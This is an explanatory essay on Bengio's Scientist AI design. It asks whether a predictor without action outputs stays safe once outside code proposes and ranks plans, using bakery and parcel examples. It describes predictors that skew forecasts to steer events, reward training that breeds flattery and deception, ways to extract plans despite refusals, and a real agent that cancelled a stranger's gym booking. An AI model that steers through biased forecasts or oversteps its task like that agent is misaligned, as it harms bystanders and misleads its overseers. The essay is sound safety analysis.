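# Does a scientific predictor without action outputs stay safe when another program proposes the actions?

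## What is a predictor without action outputs, and what is their absence meant to prevent?

A predictor without action outputs is an AI model that takes a question and some context and returns only a probability. It does not give instructions, use tools or choose a course of action. Some AI safety researchers consider such a model safer to build than an AI agent, which chooses actions to reach goals. Weather models are similar, but the predictors discussed here would accept almost any question a person can put into words.

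Suppose a bakery must deliver bread to forty shops by seven in the morning, and its dispatcher has drawn up six delivery plans. For each plan, she asks the model how likely it is that all forty shops will have their bread by seven if the lorries follow it. The model returns six numbers, and she uses the fourth plan because it has the highest, 0.83. The model didn't choose a plan or tell anyone what to do, but its numbers determined where the lorries went. The dispatcher is the operator, the person or organisation that sets the goal and runs the combined system. Each of her six plans is a candidate plan, an action or sequence of actions that somebody proposes for scoring. The model has no action outputs, which are outputs that are themselves chosen actions or instructions to carry them out.

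Whether the lack of action outputs still makes anyone safer when another program proposes the actions depends on what that lack was supposed to prevent. The fullest account comes from the Montréal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, who call their proposal Scientist AI.

### The Scientist AI design

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, start from a worry about how companies train their current systems. A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote. People have goals, such as staying alive and getting their way, so a model that imitates people well may imitate those goals too. Developers then reward the model for giving answers that human raters like or for completing tasks. This reinforces whatever behaviour gets the reward, which can include flattery and deception. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues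 (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the outcome "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified.

Their remedy is a system that models the world, including the agents in it, but has no preference about what happens. Bengio (2025) compared it to the laws of physics in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. A very good simulator of those laws would predict what people do without favoring any outcome.

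The 2025 design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories to explain the observations it receives and gives each theory a weight. Each theory is a set of cause-and-effect claims in ordinary or formal language. The weights follow Bayes' rule and are higher for theories that are short and make the observed data likely. These weights form the Bayesian posterior. The inference machine takes a question with its context, X, and a possible answer, Y, and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories according to their weights. Suppose the bakery's records fit two explanations of last winter's late deliveries equally well, ice on the bridge and a slow loading dock. If the fourth plan has a 0.9 chance of success under one explanation and 0.5 under the other, the machine should return 0.7. Bengio and colleagues consider this averaging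 a safety feature because a system that relies on one explanation may miss a danger that the other predicts. No computer can list every theory, so in practice a neural network would approximate the average, and more computing power should make the approximation more accurate.

By 2026 the parts had new names and somewhat different boundaries. The central part is now the Predictor, written Q, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. A helper model, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate hypotheses for the Predictor to evaluate before it answers. The Predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next. It is surrounded by a scaffold and a guardrail. The scaffold is ordinary code that selects the Predictor's queries and determines how its answers are used. The guardrail withholds an answer or blocks an action when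 the predicted risk of harm is too high. All of the system's actions in the world, such as web searches, happen in the scaffold.

In the 2026 design, a step called contextualisation would sort the raw data into two kinds of record before training. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of executed programs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date attached. For example, if a Flat Earth society's web page states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the record that the page makes this claim is true. Whether the Earth is accelerating upwards remains a separate statement, to which the Predictor can give a negligible probability. An operator could then ask whether something is the case, as opposed to what a person would say about it. A system that merely imitates text gives the same answer to both questions,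 which is one reason the Predictor is not meant to start as an ordinary language model.

### The pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agency comes in degrees and rests on three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which determine how much it can change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still have none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when the two are otherwise equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, although it acquires one of sorts if its designers give one class twice the weight of another. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it.

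The authors claim that the dangers of losing control over an AI require intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances together, so removing any one would deal with most of these dangers. Their design keeps intelligence, since that is the purpose of building the system. It aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and it limits affordances to computing probabilities as a backup in case some goal-directedness remains.

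The pillars look different once one applies them to the bakery as a whole.

| Pillar | In the Scientist AI by itself | In the bakery arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Cut down to returning probabilities | Lorries, drivers and whatever else the dispatcher commands |
| Goal-directedness | Removed, if training works as intended | Bread in forty shops by seven, a goal that the dispatcher brings |
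| Intelligence | Kept | The model's forecasts, together with the thought that went into the six plans |

By the authors' test, then, the dispatcher, the lorries and the model together form an agent to some degree, even though the model alone does not. They similarly observe that a language model that has learned only to reproduce the distribution of human text is not goal-directed by their definition, but that anyone can use it in a goal-directed way by writing goals into the input and letting outside code act on the output.

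The table also shows that "no action outputs" is only one of the two restrictions, and arguably the weaker. A predictor that outputs only numbers still influences events if people act on those numbers. If the bakery's model had acquired the goal of getting lorries onto the coast road, it could have given worse numbers to every plan that avoided the coast, and the dispatcher would have sent the lorries that way. Most of the work in the 2026 paper therefore goes into the other restriction, ensuring that the Predictor has no such goal.

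### Training that takes no account of consequences

Bengio and colleagues' method is consequence-invariant training, in which a Predictor is never rewarded, penalised, ranked or selected because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. This ban applies to the training objective, the rule that updates the model and the choice among its saved versions. The data stay fixed for the whole training run. If the bakery's deliveries go badly after a forecast, that outcome is not used to update the Predictor that made the forecast. It may enter a later, larger dataset as an observation to explain like any other.

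This rules out reinforcement learning, or training by reward, where the reward depends on future states of the world. It also rules out practices that look harmless, such as releasing several versions and keeping the one that forecasts best. Forecasts can change the events they are about, so selecting for future accuracy would favor a system that makes the world easier to predict or persuades its engineers to give it more computers. In his talk, Bengio extended the ban to effects that the model only anticipates, because a model that can simulate the results of a biased forecast can learn that the bias helps without trying it.

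Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line at each tick. The published forecast of the next step changes the odds of that step. Any probability the Predictor announces between one quarter and three quarters becomes the true probability, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it should announce. A predictor biased towards +10 could steer the counter there by making "right" the likelier step whenever the counter was below +10 and "left" whenever it was above, and every forecast would be correct. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because it must treat mirror-image futures alike when the starting assumptions don't distinguish them, so any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10.

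This protection has gaps, according to the paper. A predictor could still hold the counter at zero, since zero is its own mirror image. More generally, the protection is limited by how many such symmetries exist in the world, which the paper does not analyse. The symmetry is also required only of the training process, and a half-trained predictor with lopsided errors will usually lack it. The paper also describes the property as hard for an outsider to certify by watching how a system behaves.

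### What the theorem bounds

A training process that gives no reward for steering could still stumble on a predictor that steers. The central theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the chance of that happening. Fix some harmful event H. Call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H (the logarithm of the odds) by more than a set allowance over releasing nothing at all. The theorem states that at every step of training

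probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

We can interpret the right-hand side by sorting all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require a long run of coordinated errors, and very few ways of being wrong would produce one. Bengio compared this to the game of Go. If about one move in a hundred is good enough, and a player must find a hundred of them in a row, random play wins with probability 0.01 to the power 100, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to a Predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. Harm there would require the Predictor to pass a bad reply as safe at a hundred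 critical turns with each of a hundred users. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of the whole pattern would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 0.01 is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. The paper's reason for expecting C_bad to be small is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous Predictors.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, assuming that C_bad is finite and does not depend on the stage of training. The argument therefore depends mainly on the two factors being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either of them directly in practice. Experiments could refute a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them in a narrow band, but could not establish the claim on their own.

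For the dispatcher's case, it matters more that the argument covers only harms that require the Predictor to be *wrong* many times in a coordinated way. An operator with bad aims who ranks plans by accurate forecasts needs no errors at all. If accurate answers were enough to bring about H, even a perfectly honest Predictor would count as dangerous under the definition above, and dangerous Predictors would be common among well-trained ones. The argument excludes this possibility by adding the condition that the honest posterior, working behind its guardrail, stays within the allowance for harm over the whole deployment. The theorem does not establish this condition, which, according to the paper, has to be checked or assumed for each harm and each deployment.

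### How much of it exists

Scientist AI is so far a design with a mathematical argument, and no trained system has tested either. Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. They leave several linguistic premises for later experiments to test, including that a Predictor which mostly sees records of what people said will learn what it means for a statement to be true. They would accept a version that starts from an existing language model as a useful experiment, but not as a real Scientist AI. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had already noted that researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on domain-specific theories, short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems, and had yet to show that the methods could be scaled up. Their more modest near-term plan was to fine-tune an existing leading model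 to serve as a guardrail.

LawZero (2026), the nonprofit Bengio founded to pursue this research, announced the new paper on July 2 with a list of proposed experiments but no results. On July 27 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, which it intended to use to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale. The Predictor was evidently still in development then, and there is no sign that it had been publicly released. Any evidence about how predictors behave when an operator uses them to pursue her own plans will therefore have to come from other systems.

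### Questions about actions stay in the design

A predictor without action outputs can still predict the effects of actions. The dispatcher's question is an action-conditional query, a request for the probability of an outcome if a particular action were taken. It is written Q(y | x, do(a)), where x is the context, a the action and y the outcome.

The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and distinguishes setting an action from observing it. If the dispatcher hears that a driver took the coast road, she has some evidence that the inland road was closed, because drivers rarely take the coast road otherwise. If she orders the driver onto the coast road, she learns nothing about the inland road from his being there. The notation do(a) means that somebody has set the action from outside, so the Predictor should revise its estimates of what happens afterwards but not of what happened before.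 A predictor that confused the two would give poor advice on plans, because it would treat each plan as evidence of the circumstances in which people usually adopt it.

Bengio and colleagues keep such queries on purpose. They write that consequence-invariant training excludes selecting Predictors *for* the consequences of their answers but does not forbid training them to answer questions *about* consequences. Their formal requirement is narrower and covers only the case where the action is the release of one of the Predictor's own answers. Elsewhere they speak of predicting the consequences of given actions in general. The guardrail could not work without such predictions, because it estimates how likely a candidate action is to cause a specified harm. They also require training to give questions of that kind a minimum weight.

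The dispatcher can use the same knowledge to choose between plans. An action-conditional query can be about any outcome, not just harm. If the guardrail's "somebody gets hurt" is replaced with "all forty shops have their bread", a tool for vetoing actions becomes a tool for ranking them. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the system answer as if it did not exist, to stop forecasts from fulfilling themselves. This precaution doesn't change the dispatcher's ranking, because whether the lorries will be on time under the fourth plan doesn't depend on whether the model exists.

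### Misalignment, misuse and the authors' own limits

The design addresses misalignment, which is harm from goals the AI itself has acquired, but not misuse, which is harm from goals a human operator pursues with the AI. A model that skewed its forecasts to get lorries onto the coast road would be misaligned. If the dispatcher used honest forecasts to pick the plan most likely to leave a rival baker's loading bay blocked all morning, that would be misuse, and the honesty of the forecasts would make her more effective.

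Misalignment and misuse are not always easy to separate. Bengio and colleagues say that misalignment may play a part in misuse, as when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of a model despite its safety training. An operator with decent intentions can also do damage by scoring plans on a goal that leaves out something important, such as the speed limit. The 2025 paper treats misspecified goals as a fundamental difficulty with AI agents. The difficulty remains if the predictor has no goals but an operator writes one into the scaffold.

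In 2026, Bengio and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor from the scope of their argument, along with the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of one. They add that their guarantees do not preclude using the Predictor inside an agentic system, and that a scaffold which also consults an untrusted agentic model may well be agentic as a whole even though the Predictor is not. LawZero repeated both exclusions in its announcement and described agentic extensions as a direction of its current research. Bengio, answering a question after his talk, called the predictor a building block for making safe agents. So the researchers expect somebody to connect it to actions. They ask whoever writes the scaffold to make every choice outside the Predictor follow explicit criteria that people have audited, but this does not constrain an operator who writes her own scaffold and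 shows it to nobody.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues had warned more bluntly that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by building a system that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carries out the answers through outside code. Feeding in new observations after each action would keep the combined system aware of its own situation. They thought that bad actors might do this for military or economic purposes, and that it could lead to the loss of human control that the design was meant to prevent. They proposed using a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail, securing access to the system, and passing laws, and they stressed that technical measures alone would not be enough.

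In that scenario, the user still relies on the system to come up with the action. The dispatcher never asked what anybody would do, because she already had six plans and needed only a number for each.

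## How can a separate source of plans turn predictions into decisions?

The dispatcher turned her six forecasts into a decision by choosing the plan with the highest forecast. A short program could have done the same, and repeated it through the night as roads closed and drivers called in sick. Besides the predictor, the program needs only a goal and a proposer, which supplies the candidate plans. The proposer can be a language model, a search program, a person, or an enumerator (a hand-written program that lists plans by fixed rules).

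### The loop

Suppose a small shipping firm builds such a program for its parcels. One round goes like this:

1. The operator states a goal, that the parcel should arrive by Friday, and says what that is worth to her.
2. The proposer lists plans. Here an enumerator lists rail, road and air.
3. The scaffold puts each plan to the predictor and asks how likely the parcel is to arrive on time if the firm adopts it.
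4. Ordinary code combines each forecast with the worth of the goal and the price of the plan, and picks the plan with the highest score.
5. A clerk books the transport, or the program books it through the carrier's website.
6. The scaffold records what happened, a road closure for instance, and includes it in the questions for the next round.

In this loop, the predictor does only what it already did for the dispatcher. The scaffold keeps the record and includes it with every question, so the predictor needs no memory or retraining, and the loop is compatible with consequence-invariant training.

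But the firm now has an agent by one common definition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents built on language models, defines an agent by its loop of acting, observing the outcome and acting again. The parcel program runs this loop, even though its predictor only returns numbers.

Researchers already build planners this way. In *MA-WAM* (2026), which plans for several agents at once, a proposer draws a set of action sequences, and a separate world model simulates each one and adds up the predicted reward. The agents carry out only the first step of the sequence with the highest total. The planner then starts again from what they actually observe, so errors in the simulation can't build up from one round to the next. Neither the proposer nor the world model learns during planning. In *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), a language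 model picks a few promising actions from those allowed, a world model predicts the state after each, and the language model chooses among the predicted states. With five candidate actions, each step takes seven model calls, seven times as many as a standard agent that acts without looking ahead.

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) tested the loop on simple grid games without telling the player the rules. For each available move, a language model predicted the next position and reward, and the player made the move with the best prediction. After each game, the model reviewed the record to improve a written set of rules. The player's success rate reached 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake, a navigation game. An untrained player that had the true rules of Minesweeper won only 26% of the time. The loop may not explain all of the success,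 because the language model was also trained on wins and losses. The Scientist AI design forbids training its Predictor that way, so the experiment shows that the loop can work but not how well it would work with a predictor trained without rewards.

### The rule for choosing

Step 4 of the loop follows a standard formula from decision theory:

choose the a in A that maximises Σ_y Q(y | x, do(a)) · U(y) − c(a)

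For each plan, the code multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its value, adds up the products, and subtracts the plan's cost.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the parcel example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Context | Destination, deadline, weather, closures | The scaffold, from records and new observations |
| A | Set of candidate plans | Rail, road, air | The proposer |
| y | Possible outcome | On time or late | The operator |
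| Q | Probability of y under plan a | 0.70 for arriving on time by road | The predictor |
| U(y) | Worth of an outcome | 10 if on time, 0 if late | The operator |
| c(a) | Cost of a plan | 3 for road | The operator, from a price list |

The predictor supplies one of the six entries. Suppose it gives the parcel a 0.55 chance of arriving on time by rail, 0.70 by road and 0.90 by air, and the options cost 2, 3 and 9 respectively. If an on-time parcel is worth 10, rail scores 0.55 × 10 − 2 = 3.5, road scores 4 and air scores 0. Road scores highest, so the parcel goes by road.

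| Situation | Rail | Road | Air | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time is worth 10, late is worth 0 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | Road |
| On time is worth 10, late is worth 4 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 0.4 | Rail |
| On time is worth 100, late is worth 0 | 53 | 67 | 81 | Air |
| First situation again after a road closure | 3 | −1 | 0 | Rail |

The forecasts are identical in the first three rows, but the best choice differs in each. If a late parcel still has some value, punctuality matters less and cheap rail becomes slightly better than the alternatives. If the parcel is worth 100, the extra reliability of air justifies its price, as it does for any value above 30. The predictor receives no information about these changes and requires none, because the goal is specified entirely in U, which the operator writes and can rewrite between parcels.

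In the last row, the operator has changed nothing, but a road has closed and the scaffold has added this to x. The predictor now gives road a 0.20 chance of on-time delivery and rail 0.50, because other firms will be moving their freight to the trains. The code runs the same formula and chooses rail. To an outside observer, the program appears to be pursuing punctual delivery and adapting to an obstacle. That is goal-directed behaviour in the sense of the 2025 Scientist AI paper, but the preference comes from the operator's table of values, and the program adapts because it queries the predictor again with the updated x.

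Real planners separate the parts in the same way. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), scoring is a separate step. A model receives the goal and every candidate action with its predicted result, and scores each from 0 to 100, where lower is better. It is told that the predictions are uncertain and is under instructions not to reject or rewrite any of the actions. The planner in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) runs its predictor several times on each candidate and measures how much the results disagree. A weight in the scoring rule determines whether disagreement counts for or against a candidate. The researchers could test both options by flipping the sign of that weight, without changing the predictor. When the weight is zero, the planner scores candidates only by how close they are predicted to come to the goal.

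So an operator can keep her appetite for risk, like her goal, outside the predictor. But she needs the predictor to answer the right question, and an ordinary delivery record may provide the answer to a different one.

### Why the question must be about intervening

If the predictor bases its predictions on observed data without accounting for the do(a) in the formula, the firm can make a different decision.

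Suppose one parcel in five is already behind schedule when the firm books its transport, and the context doesn't show which. A parcel sent by air arrives on time with probability 0.95 if it is on schedule and 0.70 if it is behind. If the firm sends a parcel by air without knowing its state, the probability that it arrives on time is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, the figure in the example. But the firm's clerks have mostly used air for parcels that were running late, so four out of five air parcels in the old records were already behind schedule. The on-time rate for all air parcels in those records was 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75.

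A predictor that answers "how often do parcels sent by air arrive on time?" will therefore return 0.75. For the parcel worth 100, that lowers the score of air from 81 to 66, one point below road, so the program wrongly chooses road. The records are accurate, but they describe what happened when clerks chose air for their own reasons, and the program is choosing it for a different reason.

One remedy is to give the predictor more context. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, notes that observing and intervening give the same probabilities when the predictor conditions on the full state and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. If x includes the fact that the parcel is on schedule, the answer to both questions is 0.95. An operator could also specify where the plan came from. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) discusses this for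 hypothetical reports that a predictor is asked to consider. Conditioning on the reports is equivalent to intervening to set them if someone supplies them from outside, but not if the predictor models the process that generates them. By the same reasoning, a question could state that an enumerator puts air on the list for every parcel, so that its appearance there would reveal nothing about this parcel.

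An operator can also add some of the causal reasoning herself, as Madapathi's experiments show in a small way. He simulated systems of 10 or 20 linked variables and gave a planner six candidate actions at a time, each setting one or two variables. He compared two versions of the same forecasting models. One version treated the action as just another input, and the other ran inside what he calls a do-wrapper, which is ordinary code that has the model predict the next step without any action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and lets the model continue from there.

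Madapathi measured unsafe choices on a scale where 0 matches a planner that knows the true system and 1 matches one that assumes its actions change nothing. In the 10-variable systems, the wrapper lowered one conventional model's score from 0.49 to 0.38 and another's from 0.45 to 0.36. In the larger systems, it lowered the scores of all three conventional models by 0.15 to 0.25.

These systems are small and synthetic, and the preprint withdraws a much larger safety claim made in its first version. The training data also set variables at random, so the wrapper corrected how the models handled actions but didn't have to correct for biased records. Still, using the wrapper only required knowing which variables an action sets. Refusing questions that contain a do(a) might therefore not be enough to keep a predictor from being used in a planner, at least where an action's direct effects are easy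 to write down.

### Three routes from predictions to actions

Scoring outside plans is one of three ways to get actions out of a predictor, and they differ in where the plan comes from.

The operator can ask the Predictor what a skilled person would do. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn their system into an agent this way. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described a construction that would need only probabilities, not a model that writes text. For example, the operator can start with "The experienced shipping manager wrote: send this parcel by" and ask how probable it is that the next word she wrote was "road". The Predictor can assign a probability to this statement because it is true if she wrote any of the possible continuations beginning with "road". The operator asks the same about every other word, draws one according to the probabilities, adds it to the sentence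 and repeats until the plan is complete.

They offer this construction as a reason to think that the Predictor would lose none of a language model's expressive power. The claim is about what is possible in principle, and they haven't tested it. If it holds, the Predictor can still be a source of plans when its output is restricted to probabilities, but the scaffold has to sample the words.

The operator can also assume that the parcel arrived on time and ask how it probably travelled. Suppose that out of every 100 parcels the firm sends 60 by rail, 30 by road and 10 by air, and that the on-time rates are the forecasts from the first example. Then 33, 21 and 9 of them arrive on time, 63 in all. Rail carried 52% of these, so the answer is rail, mainly because the firm uses rail so much. If the operator instead assumes equal use of all three, the answer is air, with 42%, because the calculation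 leaves out price. The formula chose road, so both answers differ from it. She could get closer to the formula's choice by defining success as arriving on time at a good price.

When the operator names three options, the backwards question only ranks them. She can also use it to generate plans by combining it with the word-by-word construction and asking for the text of a plan that succeeded. The answer would then tend to resemble the better plans that people write, rather than the typical ones.

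In both of these routes, the plan is in the predictor's answers, so designers could restrict what it answers. They could have the scaffold refuse questions about what a competent agent would choose, or about which actions led to a stated success. They could also train the predictor so that it can't answer such questions well. These restrictions would also limit honest forecasts, many of which are about what people will do, such as the forecast that other firms will move their freight to the trains. To refuse reliably, the scaffold would also have to recognise such questions when an operator splits them into small pieces.

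An operator who scores plans from outside includes the plan in her question. She enters "send it by road", for example, and the predictor returns 0.70. She doesn't need the predictor to propose or recommend anything, so she can continue even if it can't propose actions and refuses to give recommendations. To stop her, designers would have to withhold forecasts about the effects of actions, but the guardrail relies on those forecasts, and so would most people who have an honest use for the system.

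An operator can also combine the routes, for example by having the predictor draft some plans and then scoring them alongside plans from other sources. If the designers stop the predictor from drafting plans, she can get drafts from an ordinary language model instead. How much she loses by switching depends on how many plans she can get without the predictor and how good they are.

### How surrounding code turns prediction into control

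*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general account of such arrangements, starting from a contrast with animals. In animals, prediction evolved as a means of controlling the body, and the parts of the brain that predict are closely wired to the parts that act. Engineers build most current AI agents by first training a model to predict text and then adding software that turns its outputs into actions. The paper calls the boundary between the model and this software the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind from body.

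The cut separates a learned core from an orchestration layer and a set of tools. The orchestration layer builds the prompts, keeps the memory and decides when to retry or stop, while the tools carry out actions and report back. The two sides exchange text or data in some other set format. The goal, the permissions and the stopping rules can all be on the software side, which in the paper's terms is exogenous control, meaning control from outside the model. In the parcel program nearly everything is exogenous, since U, A, the costs and the booking system are outside the predictor.

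The paper also notes that the cut concerns how a system runs, not how its core was trained. The core behind the cut can be trained to predict text or trained by reward. By extension, it can also be a consequence-invariant predictor, whose training would not prevent someone from attaching a planner to it.

*The Cartesian Cut* puts Scientist AI in a separate category, bounded services, which forecast, check or plan but leave the authority to act outside the model and in human hands. The parcel firm shows that a small change can turn such a service into an agent. The predictor is a bounded service while a clerk reads the scores and books the transport. If the firm lets the program do the booking, the authority to act is still outside the model but no longer in human hands. The predictor is the same in both cases, so an inspector couldn't tell the two systems apart by examining it.

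Keeping the clerk may not help much either, since a clerk who approves the top-scoring plan two hundred times a day adds a delay and perhaps little else. The paper warns that people who work with automated advice can stop being effective controllers, and that a system that can't act may still influence what people do by shaping their beliefs and options.

This paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and part of it counts against the idea that anyone can assemble a good agent. The core can pass only a limited amount of text or numbers to the software, so the engineers must work out in advance which information matters. Small changes in the format can alter how the whole system behaves. These limits matter little in the parcel problem, where one probability per plan is enough, but they would matter much more for a robot that has to catch a falling cup. The sensitivity to format also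 makes the combined system harder to assess, since an apparently minor repair to the software can let it use abilities that the model already had. Testing a predictor by itself would then understate what an operator could do with it after improving her scaffold.

### The intended safe agent has the same parts

The designers of Scientist AI also want to build agents with it, using a design that closely resembles the parcel program. *AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, September 2026) describes the plan. The scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. Before an important action goes ahead, the Predictor estimates its likely benefits and harms, along with the uncertainty. A deployment layer then applies explicit criteria and lets the action proceed, asks for further checks or human approval, or withholds it. In the paper's example, a scaffold proposes to install a software patch.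 The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the weakness, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the deployment layer compares these estimates with thresholds that people set beforehand.

In the terms above, the scaffold contains the proposer, the action a is "install the patch", and the three estimates are values of Q(y | x, do(a)). Lu and Bengio say explicitly that the agency resides in the scaffold. Their wider architecture also allows the surrounding software to request a revised plan from the proposer.

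The intended agent differs in what it does with the forecasts. A threshold rejects plans that look too dangerous and doesn't rank the ones that remain. A program can do both, however, and Madapathi's planner does. It discards every candidate whose predicted course breaks a safety condition, picks the one with the best predicted progress from the rest, and defers if none remain. We can write a simple version of this as the earlier formula with one more condition:

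choose the a in A that maximises Σ_y Q(y | x, do(a)) · U(y) − c(a), provided that Q(H | x, do(a)) < τ

where H is a harm and τ is the highest acceptable risk. If the operator deletes the last clause, she is back with the parcel program.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares ways of connecting a model that proposes actions to a world model that predicts their consequences and an evaluator that scores them. The researchers ran the proposing model alone, with the world model as an optional adviser, and with the world model as a gate that actions had to pass. After the proposing model revises an action, it decides for itself what to do next in the adviser setup, while in the gate setup the new action is checked again. The researchers also kept one proposing model fixed and swapped the predictor, which is easy to do when the parts are separate.

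A case that Lu and Bengio retell from press reports shows how a different criterion could change a decision. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The man moved up to third place and immediately asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. It was an ordinary language-model agent with no separate predictor. If it had ranked plans using accurate forecasts and a U that counted only the man's place in the queue, it would still have favoured the cancellation. A deployment layer that also checked whether somebody else would lose a booking could have stopped it with the same forecasts.

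Bengio and colleagues propose that people inspect the criteria a scaffold uses to judge candidate outputs. A scaffold may rank outputs as well as veto them, and acceptable criteria include preferring the output with the lower predicted probability of harm, scores on fixed test sets, and measures of how well calibrated the Predictor is. Bengio and colleagues consider this list sufficient for their argument and leave later work to determine which requirements every acceptable scaffold must meet.

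The Predictor contains none of these criteria. In the patch example, an engineer who wants to keep an essential service running and somebody who wants it to fail can both ask the Predictor how likely the service is to go down if the patch is installed. They should get the same probability, although the engineer gives that outcome a large negative U and the other person gives it a positive one.

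## How good must the proposed plans be?

An evaluator can rank only the plans it receives. The parcel firm's enumerator lists rail, road and air. Suppose a colleague is driving to the destination on Thursday, would take the parcel for free, and has a 0.95 chance of delivering it on time. By the firm's formula that plan scores 9.5, while road, the best plan on the list, scores 4. The program will still choose road, even with a flawless predictor, because the scaffold never queries the predictor about the colleague's car.

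The planner in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* has the same limit, and the paper puts it into a formula. Each candidate gets a weight proportional to exp(−C/λ), where C is its predicted cost and λ controls how strongly the weights favour cheap candidates. With λ at 10, the usual setting, candidates with costs of 10 and 40 get weights of about 0.95 and 0.05. An action missing from the list gets no weight at all. A language model then picks an action with these weights in view. The researchers prove that the expected cost of its choice exceeds the cost of the best possible action by at most

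selection gap + coverage gap + 2ε + λ log N

The coverage gap is the difference in cost between the best candidate on the list and the best possible action, which in the parcel example is 9.5 − 4 = 5.5. The largest error in any candidate's predicted cost is ε. The selection gap measures how much worse the final choice is than expected from the weights alone, and it is negative if the model making the choice corrects a bad forecast. The last term is the penalty for spreading the weight over N candidates. Better forecasts reduce ε but not the coverage gap, so they can't make up for a poor list of candidates.

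### How many proposals does it take?

Let p be the chance that one proposed plan works, and suppose that the proposals are independent of each other. All N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one works with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

A perfect evaluator always finds the working plan if there is one, so this is also the operator's chance of getting a working plan.

| Chance that one plan works | 10 proposals | 100 proposals | 500 proposals | 10,000 proposals |
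|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% |

If one proposed plan in 100 works, an operator who can run 500 forecasts has about a 99% chance of finding a working plan. If only one in a million works, she needs about 4.6 million forecasts for the same chance. When the fraction of plans that work (p) is small, the chance of finding one depends almost entirely on N × p, where N is the number of forecasts, so with a proposer that is ten times better she needs only a tenth as many. How good the plans must be therefore depends on how much compute each forecast takes. Scientist AI's Predictor might need a lot of compute per query, especially if it uses the Explainer, and an operator would then want a few good plans instead of thousands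 of poor ones.

Many plans vary in quality rather than simply working or failing. The best of 100 independent proposals is on average better than 99% of what the proposer would produce, but it can't be better than the best plan the proposer can produce.

The formula overestimates the chance of success if p varies from one problem to the next. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. It gave at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems after 100 attempts and for 98.44% after 10,000. If p were the same for every problem, the first figure would imply a p of about 1.8%, and the model would have solved 99% of the problems after about 260 attempts. It hadn't solved that many even after 10,000, because p was far lower than average on the hardest problems. An operator who needs a plan for one particular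 problem doesn't know in advance whether it is one of the hardest.

In the same experiments, many samples from a weaker model could beat a single sample from a more capable one, sometimes at a lower cost, as long as a reliable check picked out the correct answer. An operator with a weak proposer may therefore be able to compensate by sampling more plans. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) examined 186 geometry problems that a model got wrong when it gave only its most likely answer. When the model gave sixteen answers per problem, at least one was correct for 79% of them. But on the harder of two test sets, one of the paper's methods for choosing among the answers achieved only 12.5% of the available improvement over a majority vote.

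More proposals don't make a good plan easier to recognise. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a simple case in which all available actions are sound except one. The proposer draws from all of them at random, in the same way whichever one is unsound, so even a million proposals contain no clue about which to avoid. That information has to come from the evaluator, which in the arrangement examined here is the predictor.

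### When is a hand-written list enough?

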